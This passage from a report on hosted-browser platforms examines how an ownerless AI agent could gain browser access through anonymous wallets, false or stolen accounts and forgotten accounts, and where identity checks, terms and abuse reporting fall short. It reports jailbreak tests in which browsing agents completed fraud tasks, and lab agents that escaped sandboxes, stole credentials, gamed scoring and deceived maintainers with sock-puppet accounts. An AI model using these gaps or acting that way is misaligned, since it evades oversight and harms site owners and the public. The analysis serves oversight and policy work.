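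The foundation's list also includes withdrawing the permission, but it is less clear how a user would do this. Browserbase doesn't give an expiry date for a registration, but it warns users that ending a session does not unregister the wallet, which suggests that there is some way to unregister it. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer says that World ID 4.0, a new version of World's credential, adds key replacement and account recovery, and that AgentKit benefits from both. These features might help someone who notices that a key is missing, but not the man who has forgotten about his agent, because he would have to remember it to cancel anything.

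The engineer's main argument for AgentKit is that x402 handles payment but doesn't identify who is operating the agent. If agents can make their own payments, a few people with many agents could buy up scarce goods such as event tickets. A site that can recognise when several agents belong to the same human can limit each human to one share. AgentKit is well suited to this because the site only has to count humans and doesn't need to know whether they are supervising their agents.

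World demonstrated the idea by letting agents order hats from an online shop. According to Unchained, the shop had 500 hats and allowed one per verified human, so creating extra agents did not entitle anyone to more. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describes a similar limit at Exa, a search service for AI agents. Each human gets 100 free requests a month for each of two functions, shared among all their agents. Exa can enforce this limit because AgentBook links every wallet to an anonymous number that stands for one human.

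Browserbase could use the same number to limit how many Verified browsers each human's agents can run. It could also ban a human whose agents cause trouble, which would be much harder to get around than a ban on a wallet because nobody can register again with different eyes. But Browserbase's documentation mentions neither a limit nor a ban. The company checks only that the wallet belongs to some registered human, so under the published rules, one human's agents could apparently run a thousand Verified browsers.

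An ownerless agent has no iris to scan, so to use AgentKit it needs a wallet that a human has registered. This should keep out an agent that never had human help, but an agent whose owner registered a wallet and then lost interest would keep its access. For now, the number of registered humans also limits how many such wallets exist, and Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. The World engineer expects later versions of AgentKit to accept other evidence, such as passports with electronic chips, which would make registered wallets more common.

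### Other platforms that accept wallets

Browser Use Cloud sells sessions on similar terms. In its November 2026 documentation, Browser Use tells buyers, "Your wallet is your identity." The company automatically creates an account for a wallet the first time it is used to pay. Each payment is one dollar by default and becomes prepaid credit on that account. Browser Use describes no identity check.

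Browser Use's service can replace more of the agent than Browserbase's can. The buyer can send a task in plain words, and Browser Use supplies the AI agent and the model as well as the browser. Browser Use's *Browser Agents Can Now Pay With Crypto* adds that a human doesn't have to find the service first. Coinbase keeps a public list of services that accept x402, which an agent can search by function and price.

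Browser Use has slightly more control over wallet customers than Browserbase appears to. Because the account stays tied to the wallet, the company could presumably freeze the account and any remaining credit. A task also stops when its credit runs out, so the agent can't run up a debt. Neither the announcement nor the documentation mentions signed requests for these customers. Browser Use has advertised that its agents can get past anti-bot systems, so its customers may rely more on disguise than on sites recognizing their agents.

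Coinbase moves the money for Browser Use and may run checks of its own. xpay's *CDP Facilitator*, an entry in a directory of payment services, says Coinbase's service complies with US sanctions and does "know your transaction" (KYT) screening, which looks for suspicious payments. A directory entry by another company is weak evidence of what Coinbase does in practice. Even if the entry is right, these checks look for links to sanctioned people or suspicious money. They might catch an agent that pays with stolen funds, but an agent with ordinary earnings would have no such links.

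Wallet services change quickly. In April 2026, Steel, another platform, sold browser sessions for ten cents an hour without requiring an account. By June, it charged wallet holders one cent per action, such as copying the contents of a page, instead of billing by the hour. Buyers could also send the request through a residential proxy.

An agent may also be able to buy a session from one of a platform's customers. A preview page for StableBrowser offers Browserbase sessions to wallet holders for ten cents each. StableBrowser is then Browserbase's customer, and the wallet holder is an end user Browserbase may know nothing about. If Browserbase closed its own wallet service, resellers like StableBrowser could keep selling sessions, because Browserbase's terms don't require customers to find out who their users are.

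### Getting in through an account

An account can offer more than an anonymous wallet payment, including proxies, saved logins and, on some platforms, signed requests. An ownerless agent could open an account with false details or under the name of a person who agrees to lend it, or it could use a stolen or resold account. It could also keep using an account that its former owner no longer watches. The table compares these routes with wallet payments.

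| Route | Documented check most likely to stop it | Best recognition it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet payment alone | None at Browserbase or Browser Use; Coinbase may screen the payment | A standard browser |
| Wallet that a human registered | The AgentBook lookup, but only if the agent lacks a registered wallet's key | Browserbase's Verified browser |
| Account with false details | Bright Data's company documents and video call; Browserbase describes no equivalent | Signed requests on platforms where customers switch signing on themselves |
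| Stolen or resold account | Bright Data's monitoring for uses it has not approved | Whatever the account already has |
| Person who lends their name | Bright Data's review of intended use, followed by monitoring | Any level, if staff believe the person |
| Account whose owner has stopped watching | A repeat check of existing customers, such as Bright Data's in 2026 | Whatever the owner obtained |

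Bright Data appears so often because it describes its checks in the most detail. Its strictest checks apply to its residential proxies, so they might not protect its hosted browser.

An agent that used false details to open an account at AWS or Anchor Browser could enable signing on its own and send requests under the platform's identity without another review. At AWS, it would first have to pass whatever checks the company makes on new accounts. At Browserbase, the first person likely to ask questions is the salesperson for the Scale plan.

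Fraudulent sign-ups are common at other AI services. Okta, which sells login software, examined the logs of an AI video company that offered free trials. It found more than 105,000 attempts to force through sign-ups between June 2023 and July 2026, from 251 network addresses that probably belonged to bots. Many sign-ups also used disposable email services. Okta counted attempts, not successful accounts, and the fraudsters were people looking for free or resaleable access. The figures show that automated sign-up is routine, but not that an agent can get past a platform's checks on its own initiative.

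Okta recommends that AI companies require a passkey, a login credential tied to a device, and says it has not seen one used in any sign-up fraud it tracks. Okta sells passkey support, so it has an interest in recommending them. Passkeys also work mainly by making thousands of false accounts too expensive, and an ownerless agent may need only one account. An identity check suits that case better. According to Okta, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would ask some new customers for a government ID and a live selfie.

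**Stolen and resold accounts.** A check at sign-up does little against an account that changes hands later, because the original customer has already passed it. Okta found a scammer offering a "created" account at the video company for $40 in cryptocurrency. The scammer, who had cheated other customers before, claimed that the account would last longer than a stolen one, which the company was more likely to shut down. An agent trying to buy an account would also risk being cheated.

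Okta also found resellers that hide their users behind a pool of accounts. One of them, Poison Claude, says it collects accounts with free credit and charges customers 5–15% of the official price for using Anthropic's models. Its server accidentally exposed its user count of 881. The companies supplying the models could see the pooled accounts but not necessarily the people sending the requests. Okta doesn't report a similar market for hosted browsers, though one would cause platforms the same difficulty.

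Okta blames much of this trade on API keys that never expire, because people can copy and sell them. It wants companies to issue short-lived credentials instead. Those would limit the damage from a copied key, but not from a thief who had taken over the whole account. An agent using a stolen account gets all the recognition that the real owner earned, perhaps including Verified browsers, but the owner gets the bill and has good reason to complain.

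A person willing to lend their name to an agent can show a real passport, pay with their own card and join a video call. Identity checks alone would not reveal that an agent will use the account. Staff might notice that the person can't explain what the browsers are for, or the platform might later detect activity that doesn't match the explanation they gave.

A real name on the account gives the platform and the police someone to question. If that person can also switch the agent off, the agent is no longer truly ownerless. AgentKit removes this safeguard by letting a person register a wallet for an agent anonymously.

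An ownerless agent seems most likely to end up with a well-recognised browser when its owner has stopped watching it, because nobody has to deceive the platform. A business might open an account, describe its plans accurately and gain access to Verified browsers or signing. If it later forgets one of its agents, or closes without shutting its systems down, the agent keeps that access for as long as someone or something pays.

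Sign-up checks can't catch a forgotten agent because every answer was true when it was given. Bright Data's decision in 2026 to cut off existing residential customers who had not passed a new check comes closer to catching one, since somebody has to respond to the check. In OpenAI's product browser, a forgotten agent should stall when it reaches a payment or booking that the user has to confirm.

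An account on a monthly plan produces regular charges, and an expired card or an accountant's question about them may shut the agent down. If the agent pays from a wallet, nobody receives a bill, and as long as it earns enough to refill the wallet, the payments never give anyone a reason to ask who is running it.

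## What do the terms forbid, and what happens after an abuse report?

A platform has little reason to look at an agent that pays its bills. If the agent harms a website, though, the website's operator may complain, and the platform can close the account under its terms of use. For that to work, somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to the right account and decide to act.

### What the contracts forbid

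Browserbase's terms, dated 1 August 2025, forbid customers from using the service to break the law, exploit children, send spam or impersonate any person or organisation. They also forbid any conduct that, in Browserbase's judgement, may harm the company or its users or expose them to liability.

A second list protects Browserbase's own systems. Customers may not overload the platform, attack it, put viruses on it or try to break into its servers. They may not open several accounts to get around usage limits. The list also forbids using "any robot, spider, or other automatic device" to access the platform, an odd rule for a company whose customers rent browsers for their programs to use. Browserbase probably took it from a template for ordinary websites.

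A customer who overloads Browserbase therefore breaks a specific rule, while one who overloads a small shop's website breaks only the general ban on unlawful use, if the overloading is unlawful at all. Browserbase can end anyone's access "for any or no reason", so it doesn't need a specific rule to act. But if it had specific rules, customers would know in advance what counts as abuse, and a shop could cite those rules in a complaint.

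Anchor Browser's May 2025 terms are even more one-sided, with all ten "Subscription Restrictions" protecting Anchor's own service or business. The terms separately require customers to obey the law and keep fraudulent or malicious material out of the data they submit.

Anchor also has less freedom than Browserbase to remove a customer. It can suspend service immediately if a customer breaks one of the ten restrictions, if suspension is necessary to prevent material harm to Anchor or its other customers, or if the law or a government body requires it. For other serious breaches, Anchor must give the customer written notice and 15 days to fix the problem before ending the contract. Fraud against an outside shop doesn't clearly justify immediate suspension, although Anchor could argue that losing Cloudflare's trust would harm its other customers.

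Cloudflare's *Service-Specific Terms* (2026) do more to protect outsiders. Customers of its developer platform, which runs their programs on Cloudflare's servers, promise not to flood anyone with traffic or do anything else "to intentionally harm another party's rights". The terms don't list Browser Run among the products they cover, so they may not apply to Cloudflare's hosted browsers.

| Subject | Browserbase | Anchor Browser | Cloudflare's developer platform |
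|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to other websites | Covered by the bans on unlawful use, spam and impersonation | Covered by the duty to obey the law and the rules on submitted data | Bans flooding attacks, phishing and intentional harm to others' rights |
| False identities | Bans impersonation and requires accurate registration details | No specific ban | Bans project addresses that use other people's or companies' names |
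| Creating accounts on other websites | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Resale | Businesses may build products on the platform but not copy it | Bans resale and access for third parties | Customers may offer some functions to their end users |
| Ending service | At any time, for any reason | After 15 days' notice, or immediate suspension in listed cases | May suspend on suspicion but has no duty to |

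A reseller like StableBrowser would breach Anchor's terms, but it is not clear that it would breach Browserbase's. For an ownerless agent, the rules on reselling matter less than the lack of a specific rule on creating accounts, because the agent would need accounts to get money and computing power. Opening an account under an invented name may break the law or the rules of the website where the account is opened, but the platforms leave it to the customer to determine whether it does.

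Some smaller services have written rules that deal more directly with these problems. Driftstack's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) prohibits both certain targets and certain techniques. Driftstack holds the customer responsible because the customer chooses the website and supplies the login. Mozilla's *Terms of Service* for Tabstack, an API for developers, forbid customers to hide their own or their app's identity when they use it, or to share or sell keys. But Mozilla, like Cloudflare, reserves the right to act without accepting a duty to do so. Mozilla's right is to monitor how customers use the service.

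A website harmed by a platform's customer can't easily rely on any of these promises, because it isn't a party to the contract. Anchor states that its agreement gives rights only to Anchor and the customer. Browserbase disclaims responsibility "to anyone" for whether it enforces its terms. It also disclaims any duty to review material before users post it, though that clause seems to concern posts on Browserbase's own site rather than browser sessions.

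### Does anyone have to answer for the agent?

None of these contracts requires a person to supervise an agent. Anchor's comes closest to requiring a responsible organisation. Its customers promise that they are properly organised and in good standing under the law where they were formed, but an ownerless agent is not a company. It is also not one of Anchor's "Users", because the contract limits that term to employees of the customer or a related company.

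Browserbase requires account holders to keep their contact details current and to ask for written permission before transferring an account. A person who sells an account to an agent, or gives one away, without that permission would therefore breach the terms. Someone who stops paying attention to an account might not breach them, because Browserbase doesn't require customers to watch their agents, answer messages within a set time or close accounts they no longer use.

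The terms are also a weak deterrent because an ownerless agent can't be sued. If it breaks them, Browserbase can cut it off, but Browserbase could do that without the terms. The terms date from four months before Browserbase started selling sessions to anonymous wallets. Their rules on usernames, passwords and registration details barely apply to a buyer who provides none of these.

Unpaid bills might stop a forgotten agent sooner than a breach of the terms would. Anchor invoices customers who use more than their prepaid credit. Payment is due in 30 days, and Anchor can suspend service once it is seven days late. The agent could continue for at least 37 days after the invoice arrives, and indefinitely if somebody or something keeps paying.

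### What a platform can see

A platform can usually learn much more about a customer than a website can. Browserbase's *Privacy Policy* (2024) lists the customer's name, email address, phone number, billing address, last four card digits, IP address, and the location inferred from that address. Stripe collects the full card details. A customer who pays from a wallet may supply only the payment and an IP address.

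According to its privacy notice, Kernel (2025) logs every address that an automated session visits, when the session starts and ends, and whether the task succeeds. It may also collect screenshots, input and output, and page structure. It doesn't store page content or full session video unless the customer sets that up. In 2025, Kernel's free plan included live view and logs, so even customers who paid no subscription could watch a session as it ran.

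Kernel keeps activity logs for up to 30 days by default, backups for up to 35 days and billing records for seven years. It keeps account details until the customer deletes the account, or for 90 days after a long period of inactivity. Two months after a fraudulent purchase, Kernel would still know which customers had paid it in the month of the purchase, but might no longer know which of them had visited the shop.

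Customers have some control over the evidence. Kernel lets them change how long it keeps logs. Browserbase records sessions for debugging, but under its terms recording is optional, and customers should not use it unless they have adequate privacy practices. A careless business that follows this advice would leave recording off, so Browserbase would have less evidence about the customers most likely to lose control of an agent.

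Browser Use's *Privacy Policy* doesn't cover personal information that the company processes on behalf of others. Its *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), which is part of the customer's contract, covers data processing. A website operator who reads only the privacy policy therefore won't learn what Browser Use does with personal information from customers' sessions.

The platforms allow themselves to use their records against abuse. Browserbase may use personal data to detect and investigate "potentially illegal or prohibited activities", Kernel lists preventing abuse and fraud among its purposes, and Anchor may audit customers' use of its service. However, none of the three describes routine screening.

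Even a complete recording may not reveal that an agent has no owner. An agent logging in to a cloud provider, choosing a server and paying could make the same clicks whether a company had asked for the server or the agent was acting for nobody. Staff would need to contact the account holder, and even then the agent might write the reply.

### When one company controls the browser and the model

Browserbase can record a click without knowing why the agent made it, because the user's instruction and the model's response may be on other companies' machines. With ChatGPT, OpenAI has access to both the user's request and the pages the browser visits.

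Suppose two agents open the same sign-up page. One is helping a man register with his new electricity supplier, and the other is opening the first of 40 accounts under invented names. The first few minutes could look identical in a platform's logs. OpenAI could tell the agents apart before either browser opened a page, because it would have both requests. It can train its model to refuse the second task and check whether the first agent does only what the man asked for.

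On Browserbase, whether the model refuses a harmful task depends on which model the customer chooses, and training can weaken or remove refusals in models with downloadable weights. A platform that accepts any model therefore can't rely on the model to reject harmful tasks.

OpenAI's confirmation prompts instead check whether anyone is still paying attention. An unattended task should stop at the first new website, booking or payment. But approval shows only that somebody or something with access to the account responded, and a task that just reads familiar websites might never need it. Owning the model doesn't guarantee control either, since laboratories' own test agents exceeded their tasks in 2026.

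Some platforms fall between these two arrangements. Browser Use, for example, receives the customer's instruction when it supplies the agent and the model as well as the browser. In the terms for its AI services, Cloudflare relies more on a promise from customers, who must have all the permissions needed for any action the AI takes on their behalf and are solely responsible for the result. Unlike a refusal or an unanswered confirmation prompt, such a promise doesn't stop a harmful action.

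OpenAI's controls also apply only to its own product. If ChatGPT refuses a task, the user can rent a browser from another company and connect a more compliant model. Model-level controls can protect the reputation of OpenAI's browser, but they don't stop an agent with its own model from renting a browser elsewhere.

### Following one complaint

Suppose an agent uses a Browserbase browser to buy a camera with a stolen card on 3 March. The cardholder disputes the charge, and the shop hears about it on 9 April, 37 days later. If Browserbase kept a recording for 30 days, it deleted the recording a week before the shop heard about the dispute.

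The shop first has to work out whom to contact. If the session was signed and the shop stored the signature headers, those headers point to Browserbase. Without a signature, the shop may have only a user-agent string and a network address. Dark Visitors' *What Is Browserbase?* gives an example Browserbase user-agent string that looks like ordinary Chrome on Linux and doesn't contain the company's name.

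The network address may not help either. If the agent used a residential proxy, the address leads to a household that had nothing to do with the purchase. If the address belongs to a cloud company, the shop can complain to that company. Google asks people reporting abuse on its cloud service for full request headers and logs, if they have them, and prefers a separate report for each address. Akamai's cloud business warns that it may share a complainant's details with the customer concerned. Here that customer would be Browserbase, which might recognise the session, but the complaint would have to go through the cloud company first.

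The shop could also ask its bot-management company to block similar traffic and check whether other sites had the same trouble. But if Browserbase signs for all its customers with a shared key, the bot-management company can't tell which customer bought the camera.

Browserbase's terms list one support address for feedback, technical help and all other communications. They don't mention a separate channel for abuse reports or a deadline for answering them. BrowserCat, a smaller hosted-browser company, does invite people in its *Terms of Service* to report users who break the rules.

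Once the complaint reaches the right employee, the time and page address may be enough to find the session and the account, if the logs still exist. Browserbase reserves the right to disclose a customer's identity to the police or in response to a court order. It doesn't promise to tell the shop anything, so the shop may never learn who the customer was or whether Browserbase closed the account.

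The customer may not be the one responsible for the abuse. If it runs an app with thousands of users, it has to search its own records for the person who gave the instruction. This is a second point where tracing can fail, because the customer may not know who its users are. If the customer is itself an ownerless agent, Browserbase's message may go to an inbox the agent controls and alert it to the investigation.

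Bright Data, the proxy seller, has a procedure that avoids some of these delays. Its compliance team checks that the report and the person making it are genuine, then blocks the website the customer is allegedly targeting before it finishes investigating. The procedure also sets out who investigates and whom they must notify inside and outside the company.

A hosted-browser platform could do the same. Within hours, it could stop its browsers from visiting the camera shop, even if finding the customer took weeks or proved impossible. This would work against an ownerless agent, because it would protect the shop from that platform's browsers without anyone having to find an owner. However, if the platform couldn't yet tell which account was responsible, honest customers would lose access to the shop too. The agent could also move on to another shop.

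We found no published response time, transparency report or account suspension for any of the hosted-browser platforms compared here. This is only weak evidence of inaction, because a company can close abusive accounts without announcing it. But it means a shop can't know whether Browserbase usually handles such complaints in a day or a month, or whether it handles them at all.

### When Cloudflare withdraws Verified status

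Cloudflare can put pressure on a platform even if it can't identify the customer who caused the trouble. Its policy is to remove a service from its global allowlist for breaching any of the requirements for Verified status. Lee and Elmore likewise write in their post on good and bad bots that a bot that abuses trust "will be unverified". Cloudflare's directory can also track badly behaved bots, so a platform that lost its status might remain in Cloudflare's records.

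Cloudflare's examples of a breach include an operator registering network addresses that other services also use, adding a block of addresses without telling Cloudflare, or leaving a security flaw unpatched. They also include an attacker taking over the addresses, and traffic that doesn't match the purpose the operator disclosed. These examples mostly suit a service that one organisation directs. A platform could keep its addresses secure and describe its business accurately while a customer used its browsers for fraud.

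The general requirements may still cover that case, because a Verified bot must not attack sites or evade their owners' preferences. But Cloudflare doesn't explain how it counts violations by one of an intermediary's customers. It might treat a thousand fraudulent sessions as a thousand violations by the intermediary, or as one customer's misconduct that the intermediary failed to notice. The policy doesn't specify a violation threshold, a notice period or a way to appeal.

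As of 18 October 2026, Cloudflare threatened to remove only the service that broke its policy. By 16 November, it had added that it may revoke Verified status for every bot an organisation owns or operates. Cloudflare may do this if the organisation repeatedly violates the policy, for example by failing to identify its agents consistently, or if it follows the policy with one bot while violating it with another.

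This could affect at least two Kernel services. Cloudflare Radar's *Kernel* lists the company's hosted browsers as an intermediary, while Cloudflare Radar's *Kernel Search* lists a separate crawler that only Kernel directs. Trouble with the browsers threatened only their status under the October wording, but under the November wording the search crawler could also lose its status after repeated violations, even if it had always followed the rules.

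The new clause makes it harder for a company to run one well-behaved bot for appearances while another breaks the rules. It also gives platforms with several products more reason to look for abusive customers. But an agent that caused the penalty could open an account with a competitor the same day.

Cloudflare has a conflict of interest here too, because it sells its own hosted browser, Browser Run. If it removed Browserbase or Kernel from the list, some of their customers might move to Browser Run. Nothing suggests that Cloudflare has misused this power, but published thresholds and a right of appeal would make its decisions easier to trust.

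### Solving CAPTCHAs while promising trust

Browserbase asks websites to trust its browsers, but it also helps customers get past the checks websites use against bots. In May 2026, it solved CAPTCHAs by default in all sessions unless customers switched this off. Each solve could take up to 30 seconds, and according to the documentation, proxies improve the success rate. By November, only paid plans included CAPTCHA solving.

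Browserbase argues that bot protection often blocks all automation "regardless of intent", including legitimate work such as website testing. It says the protection companies themselves recognise its Verified browsers, which therefore don't try to evade detection. This is a good defence of Verified browsers on sites whose protection company has agreed to recognise them. It doesn't cover an ordinary session that meets a CAPTCHA because nobody has recognised it, since a program then solves a puzzle meant to keep programs out.

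Browserbase also says it resolves these challenges through "partnerships with CAPTCHA providers". The phrase could mean companies that make the puzzles, in which case Browserbase might be using a pass that the maker agreed to, or companies that sell solutions, in which case it is bypassing the site's check. Either way, the site's owner may not have agreed.

These features have better justifications than the partnerships. A CAPTCHA tests only whether a visitor is human, so failing one doesn't show that the visitor is dishonest. The woman who asks Instinct to book her a table has as much reason to see the booking page as someone who visits it herself. Residential proxies can also have honest uses, such as checking what a shop charges customers in another country.

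However, a site may use a CAPTCHA to limit automated buying, even by honest people. A concert venue, for example, may want fans to buy tickets in person rather than through agents. The tools also work for dishonest customers. Browserbase's $20 plan includes both tools, so an ownerless agent on that plan could get past some sites' defences without a Verified browser.

Browserbase's rules for customers are also looser than Cloudflare's rules for Browserbase. Cloudflare requires verified bots to obey robots.txt, but Browserbase only recommends that customers read a site's terms and check robots.txt "when applicable", and its terms of use don't mention the file. Browserbase therefore depends on its customers to follow a standard they never explicitly agreed to.

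According to Known Agents' *What is Browserbase?*, 7% of the top websites it tracks had robots.txt rules for Browserbase in November 2026. Although Known Agents measures visits across thousands of websites, it hadn't seen enough activity to judge whether Browserbase's browsers obeyed those rules. That is surprising for a company of Browserbase's size, and one likely explanation is that most of its sessions don't identify themselves. Cloudflare's November clause penalises organisations that repeatedly fail to identify their agents consistently, but Cloudflare hasn't made clear whether a customer's unsigned session counts as one of Browserbase's agents.

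## What abuse has been observed or tested so far?

When a hosted browser doesn't identify itself, a site's operators may never learn that abuse came from one. This makes it hard to measure how platforms' customers behave, and the available evidence mixes several kinds of event. People misuse browsers they rent, researchers test whether browsing agents will carry out abusive tasks, and authorized agents exceed the tasks they were given. An ownerless agent renting a browser would be different from all of these.

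### What people do with rented browsers

Bot-management companies are well placed to measure abuse by customers of hosted browser platforms, but they also sell protection against it. Most of their published figures don't measure this abuse.

TollBit (2025), which helps publishers charge AI companies for access to their pages, names Browserbase and Hyperbrowser as suppliers of "masked web agents". These are rented browsers that publishers can't distinguish from human visitors. The term describes only how the traffic looks, so it could apply to an agent comparing prices or one committing fraud.

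Lee and Elmore report more data from Cloudflare, whose Precursor tool made 206 million assessments of visitors' behaviour in a single day. Suspicious behaviour often began in the middle of a session, so a check at the start would miss it. Control also often passed from a person to an agent and back, so even classifying a session as human or automated can be difficult. Lee and Elmore give no rate of abuse or breakdown by platform.

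CISO Platform's *cside Research Reveals AI Agent Attackers Use Stealth Browsers* reports that the security company cside ran AI agents against two major bot-detection products 100 times, using browsers altered to look like those of ordinary visitors, and 81 attempts succeeded. However, cside sells a competing product, and a marketing consultant wrote the article. The article also cites an academic study in which disguised bots got past commercial detection about 53% of the time on average. Both tests covered disguised browsers in general, so neither figure measures how often customers of hosted-browser platforms commit abuse.

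The article also describes a site owner whose monthly hosting bill rose from $30 to $1,933 because of automated traffic that the site's bot protection didn't flag. Automated traffic can therefore be expensive for a site even when it involves no fraud. The article doesn't identify who sent the traffic in this case.

Browserbase's *Billions of agents, one internet* contrasts the hundreds of businesses that use the company's service with "thousands of bad actors" who use bots for fraud and copyright infringement. It doesn't say whether any of those bad actors are customers. Some probably are, given how many fraudulent sign-ups Okta found at an AI video company, but none of these sources supports an estimate of the number.

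### The dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, whose AI reads web pages to answer questions, of covert crawling. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken other companies' Browserbase traffic for Perplexity's.

Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) reports that customers complained Perplexity could still get their content after they had barred it in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. Cloudflare then bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all bots from them, and asked Perplexity what was there. Perplexity described the pages in detail.

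According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, requests arrived from addresses outside Perplexity's published list, presented as coming from Chrome on a Mac. Cloudflare used machine learning and network signals to recognise these requests elsewhere, and estimated their volume at 3–6 million a day, compared with 20–25 million from Perplexity-User. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic. ChatGPT stopped when it met the same restrictions.

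TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* quotes Perplexity as saying the 3–6 million requests were "unrelated traffic from BrowserBase". Perplexity said it used Browserbase only for specialised tasks, with fewer than 45,000 requests a day. If so, it accounted for at most 1.5% of the traffic Cloudflare blamed on it. Perplexity also said its visits answered users' questions and were not covert crawling. Search Engine Land's *AI search fight* reports that Perplexity accused Cloudflare of either seeking publicity or being technically incompetent.

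Perplexity's explanation could undermine the traffic estimate without undermining the test on the new domains. Perplexity's answers described pages that hardly anyone else had a reason to visit, so some browser or program had probably fetched them for Perplexity. If it was a rented Browserbase browser, Perplexity was the customer directing it. Perplexity can fairly point out that Cloudflare's staff had asked about the pages, but Cloudflare had also blocked Perplexity-User from them.

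The estimate of 3–6 million requests is easier to doubt. If Perplexity visited the test domains through Browserbase, Cloudflare's method of identifying those visits might also have counted requests from other Browserbase customers. Cloudflare doesn't mention Browserbase or explain how it ruled this out.

The undeclared visitor's user-agent string identified its computer as a Mac, which fits Perplexity's explanation poorly because ordinary Browserbase sessions run on Linux and its Verified sessions appear to run on Windows by default. This is weak evidence against Perplexity, since these descriptions of Browserbase are more recent than the dispute and a user-agent string is easy to change.

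Browserbase was best placed to settle whose traffic it was because it can link each session to an account. In an undated post, it names both companies but does not say which was right about the traffic. Perplexity says it was a customer, and Cloudflare added Browserbase to its list of signed agents the same month, so Browserbase had commercial reasons to avoid taking sides. It instead proposes automatically restricting agents that misbehave and giving website owners a way to notify the agents' owners.

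These statements don't establish who was right. Perplexity may have used undeclared browsers to enter sites that had blocked it, and Cloudflare may also have blamed Perplexity for traffic from other Browserbase customers. Signing requests with Browserbase's shared key would not have resolved the dispute, but customer-specific keys would have let Cloudflare count Perplexity's signed requests directly.

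An ownerless agent using the same platform would be even harder to identify. Cloudflare already suspected Perplexity and could check by querying Perplexity's public product about unpublished pages, but an ownerless agent might have no public product to query.

### Tests of agents on abusive tasks

hCaptcha, which sells CAPTCHAs and other bot defences, tested what browsing agents do when a person asks them to commit abuse. For hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025), its staff tested five agents in October 2025 on 20 common kinds of abuse. These included opening multiple accounts, testing lists of card numbers and impersonating a customer to a support desk. The testers first asked in plain English. If an agent refused, they reworded the request and, if necessary, used a basic jailbreak, a way of asking that gets around a model's safety training.

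| Agent | Cases counted | Completed | Refused | Needed one or more retries | Lacked a necessary feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 19 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Computer Use | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini Computer Use | 16 | 14 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Manus AI | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Perplexity Comet | 18 | 15 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| All five | 89 | 81 | 2 | 15 | 16 |

The agents completed 81 of the 89 cases, or 91%, and hCaptcha recorded only two refusals. Several agents reset another person's password, sometimes after the tester claimed to have permission. Others filled in payment forms with expiry dates and security codes that nobody had given them.

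The columns don't add up, so the exact rates are less reliable than the general pattern. For example, hCaptcha reports that Claude completed all 18 of its counted cases, but also lists three in which Claude lacked a feature. The categories may overlap, or hCaptcha may have counted some cases differently.

Most failures happened because the agent lacked a feature. Atlas, for example, couldn't open Chrome's inspection panel or add cookies to take over a signed-in session. These limits offer little protection on a hosted-browser platform, because customers there control the browser through the same protocol that the inspection panel uses.

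"Completed" may also overstate the harm. hCaptcha doesn't identify the websites it used or say whether they had bot protection. An agent can finish a payment form by inventing a security code, but a bank would probably reject the payment. The results show that the agents would attempt the tasks and could often carry out the steps, but not how often they would succeed against a well-protected shop.

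hCaptcha has a commercial interest in the result, and recommends its own analysis of users' behaviour as the safest defence. Wolffarth (2025), in *Browser Agents Are Racing Ahead. Their Safety Isn't*, repeats the findings, but he is a manager at hCaptcha, so his article isn't independent confirmation. The tests are also a year old, and newer versions of the agents may behave differently.

A person gave the agents their instructions, so the tests mainly show how agents respond to a dishonest user. In one case, however, Comet went beyond its instructions. The tester asked it to find hidden data, and it attacked the website's database, a method the tester had not suggested.

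### Laboratory agents that exceeded their task

Agents at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) went much further beyond their instructions in July 2026. Both organisations were testing how well models could find and exploit security flaws, and both had switched off some of the safeguards that the public versions have.

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on machines it had tried to isolate from the internet. The agents reached the internet through flaws in an internal service for downloading software. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production workers (the programs that process datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories.

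The agents were trying to do well in OpenAI's test. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to steal the answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026). Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts more weight on attempts to deceive the scoring software. He writes that the agents developed a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the software accept it.

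OpenAI's account of the intrusion describes agents using a browser on another company's servers, but doesn't mention a rented browser session. The browser was part of a public screenshot service, which normally opens a web page and returns a picture of it. The agents got the service to open a page containing their own code, which requested information from other sites. The agents then read the answers in the picture. This gave them brief, limited control of a hosted browser. They were looking for a way to reach other sites from a restricted network, and nothing suggests that they chose the service for its reputation.

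The agents also used other people's accounts. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. At a storage provider that OpenAI calls Organization 1, agents used an exposed account for five days to store attack files and stolen credentials.

The agents also took over a customer's application at Modal, which rents out computing power, and used it to relay their requests. Modal confirmed that nobody had broken into its own platform. An agent could likewise reach a hosted browser by taking over an application that already has access to one.

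AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to break out of their test environment. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 was in more of the runs (43 compared with 35), but this explains little of the difference. Most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent pursuing a single plan, so the count is a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

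That agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, the agent opened a GitHub account and then a second one "masquerading as another human user" to endorse the change. It also sent deceptive emails to the project's maintainers. When someone publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used the second account to back up its denial. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

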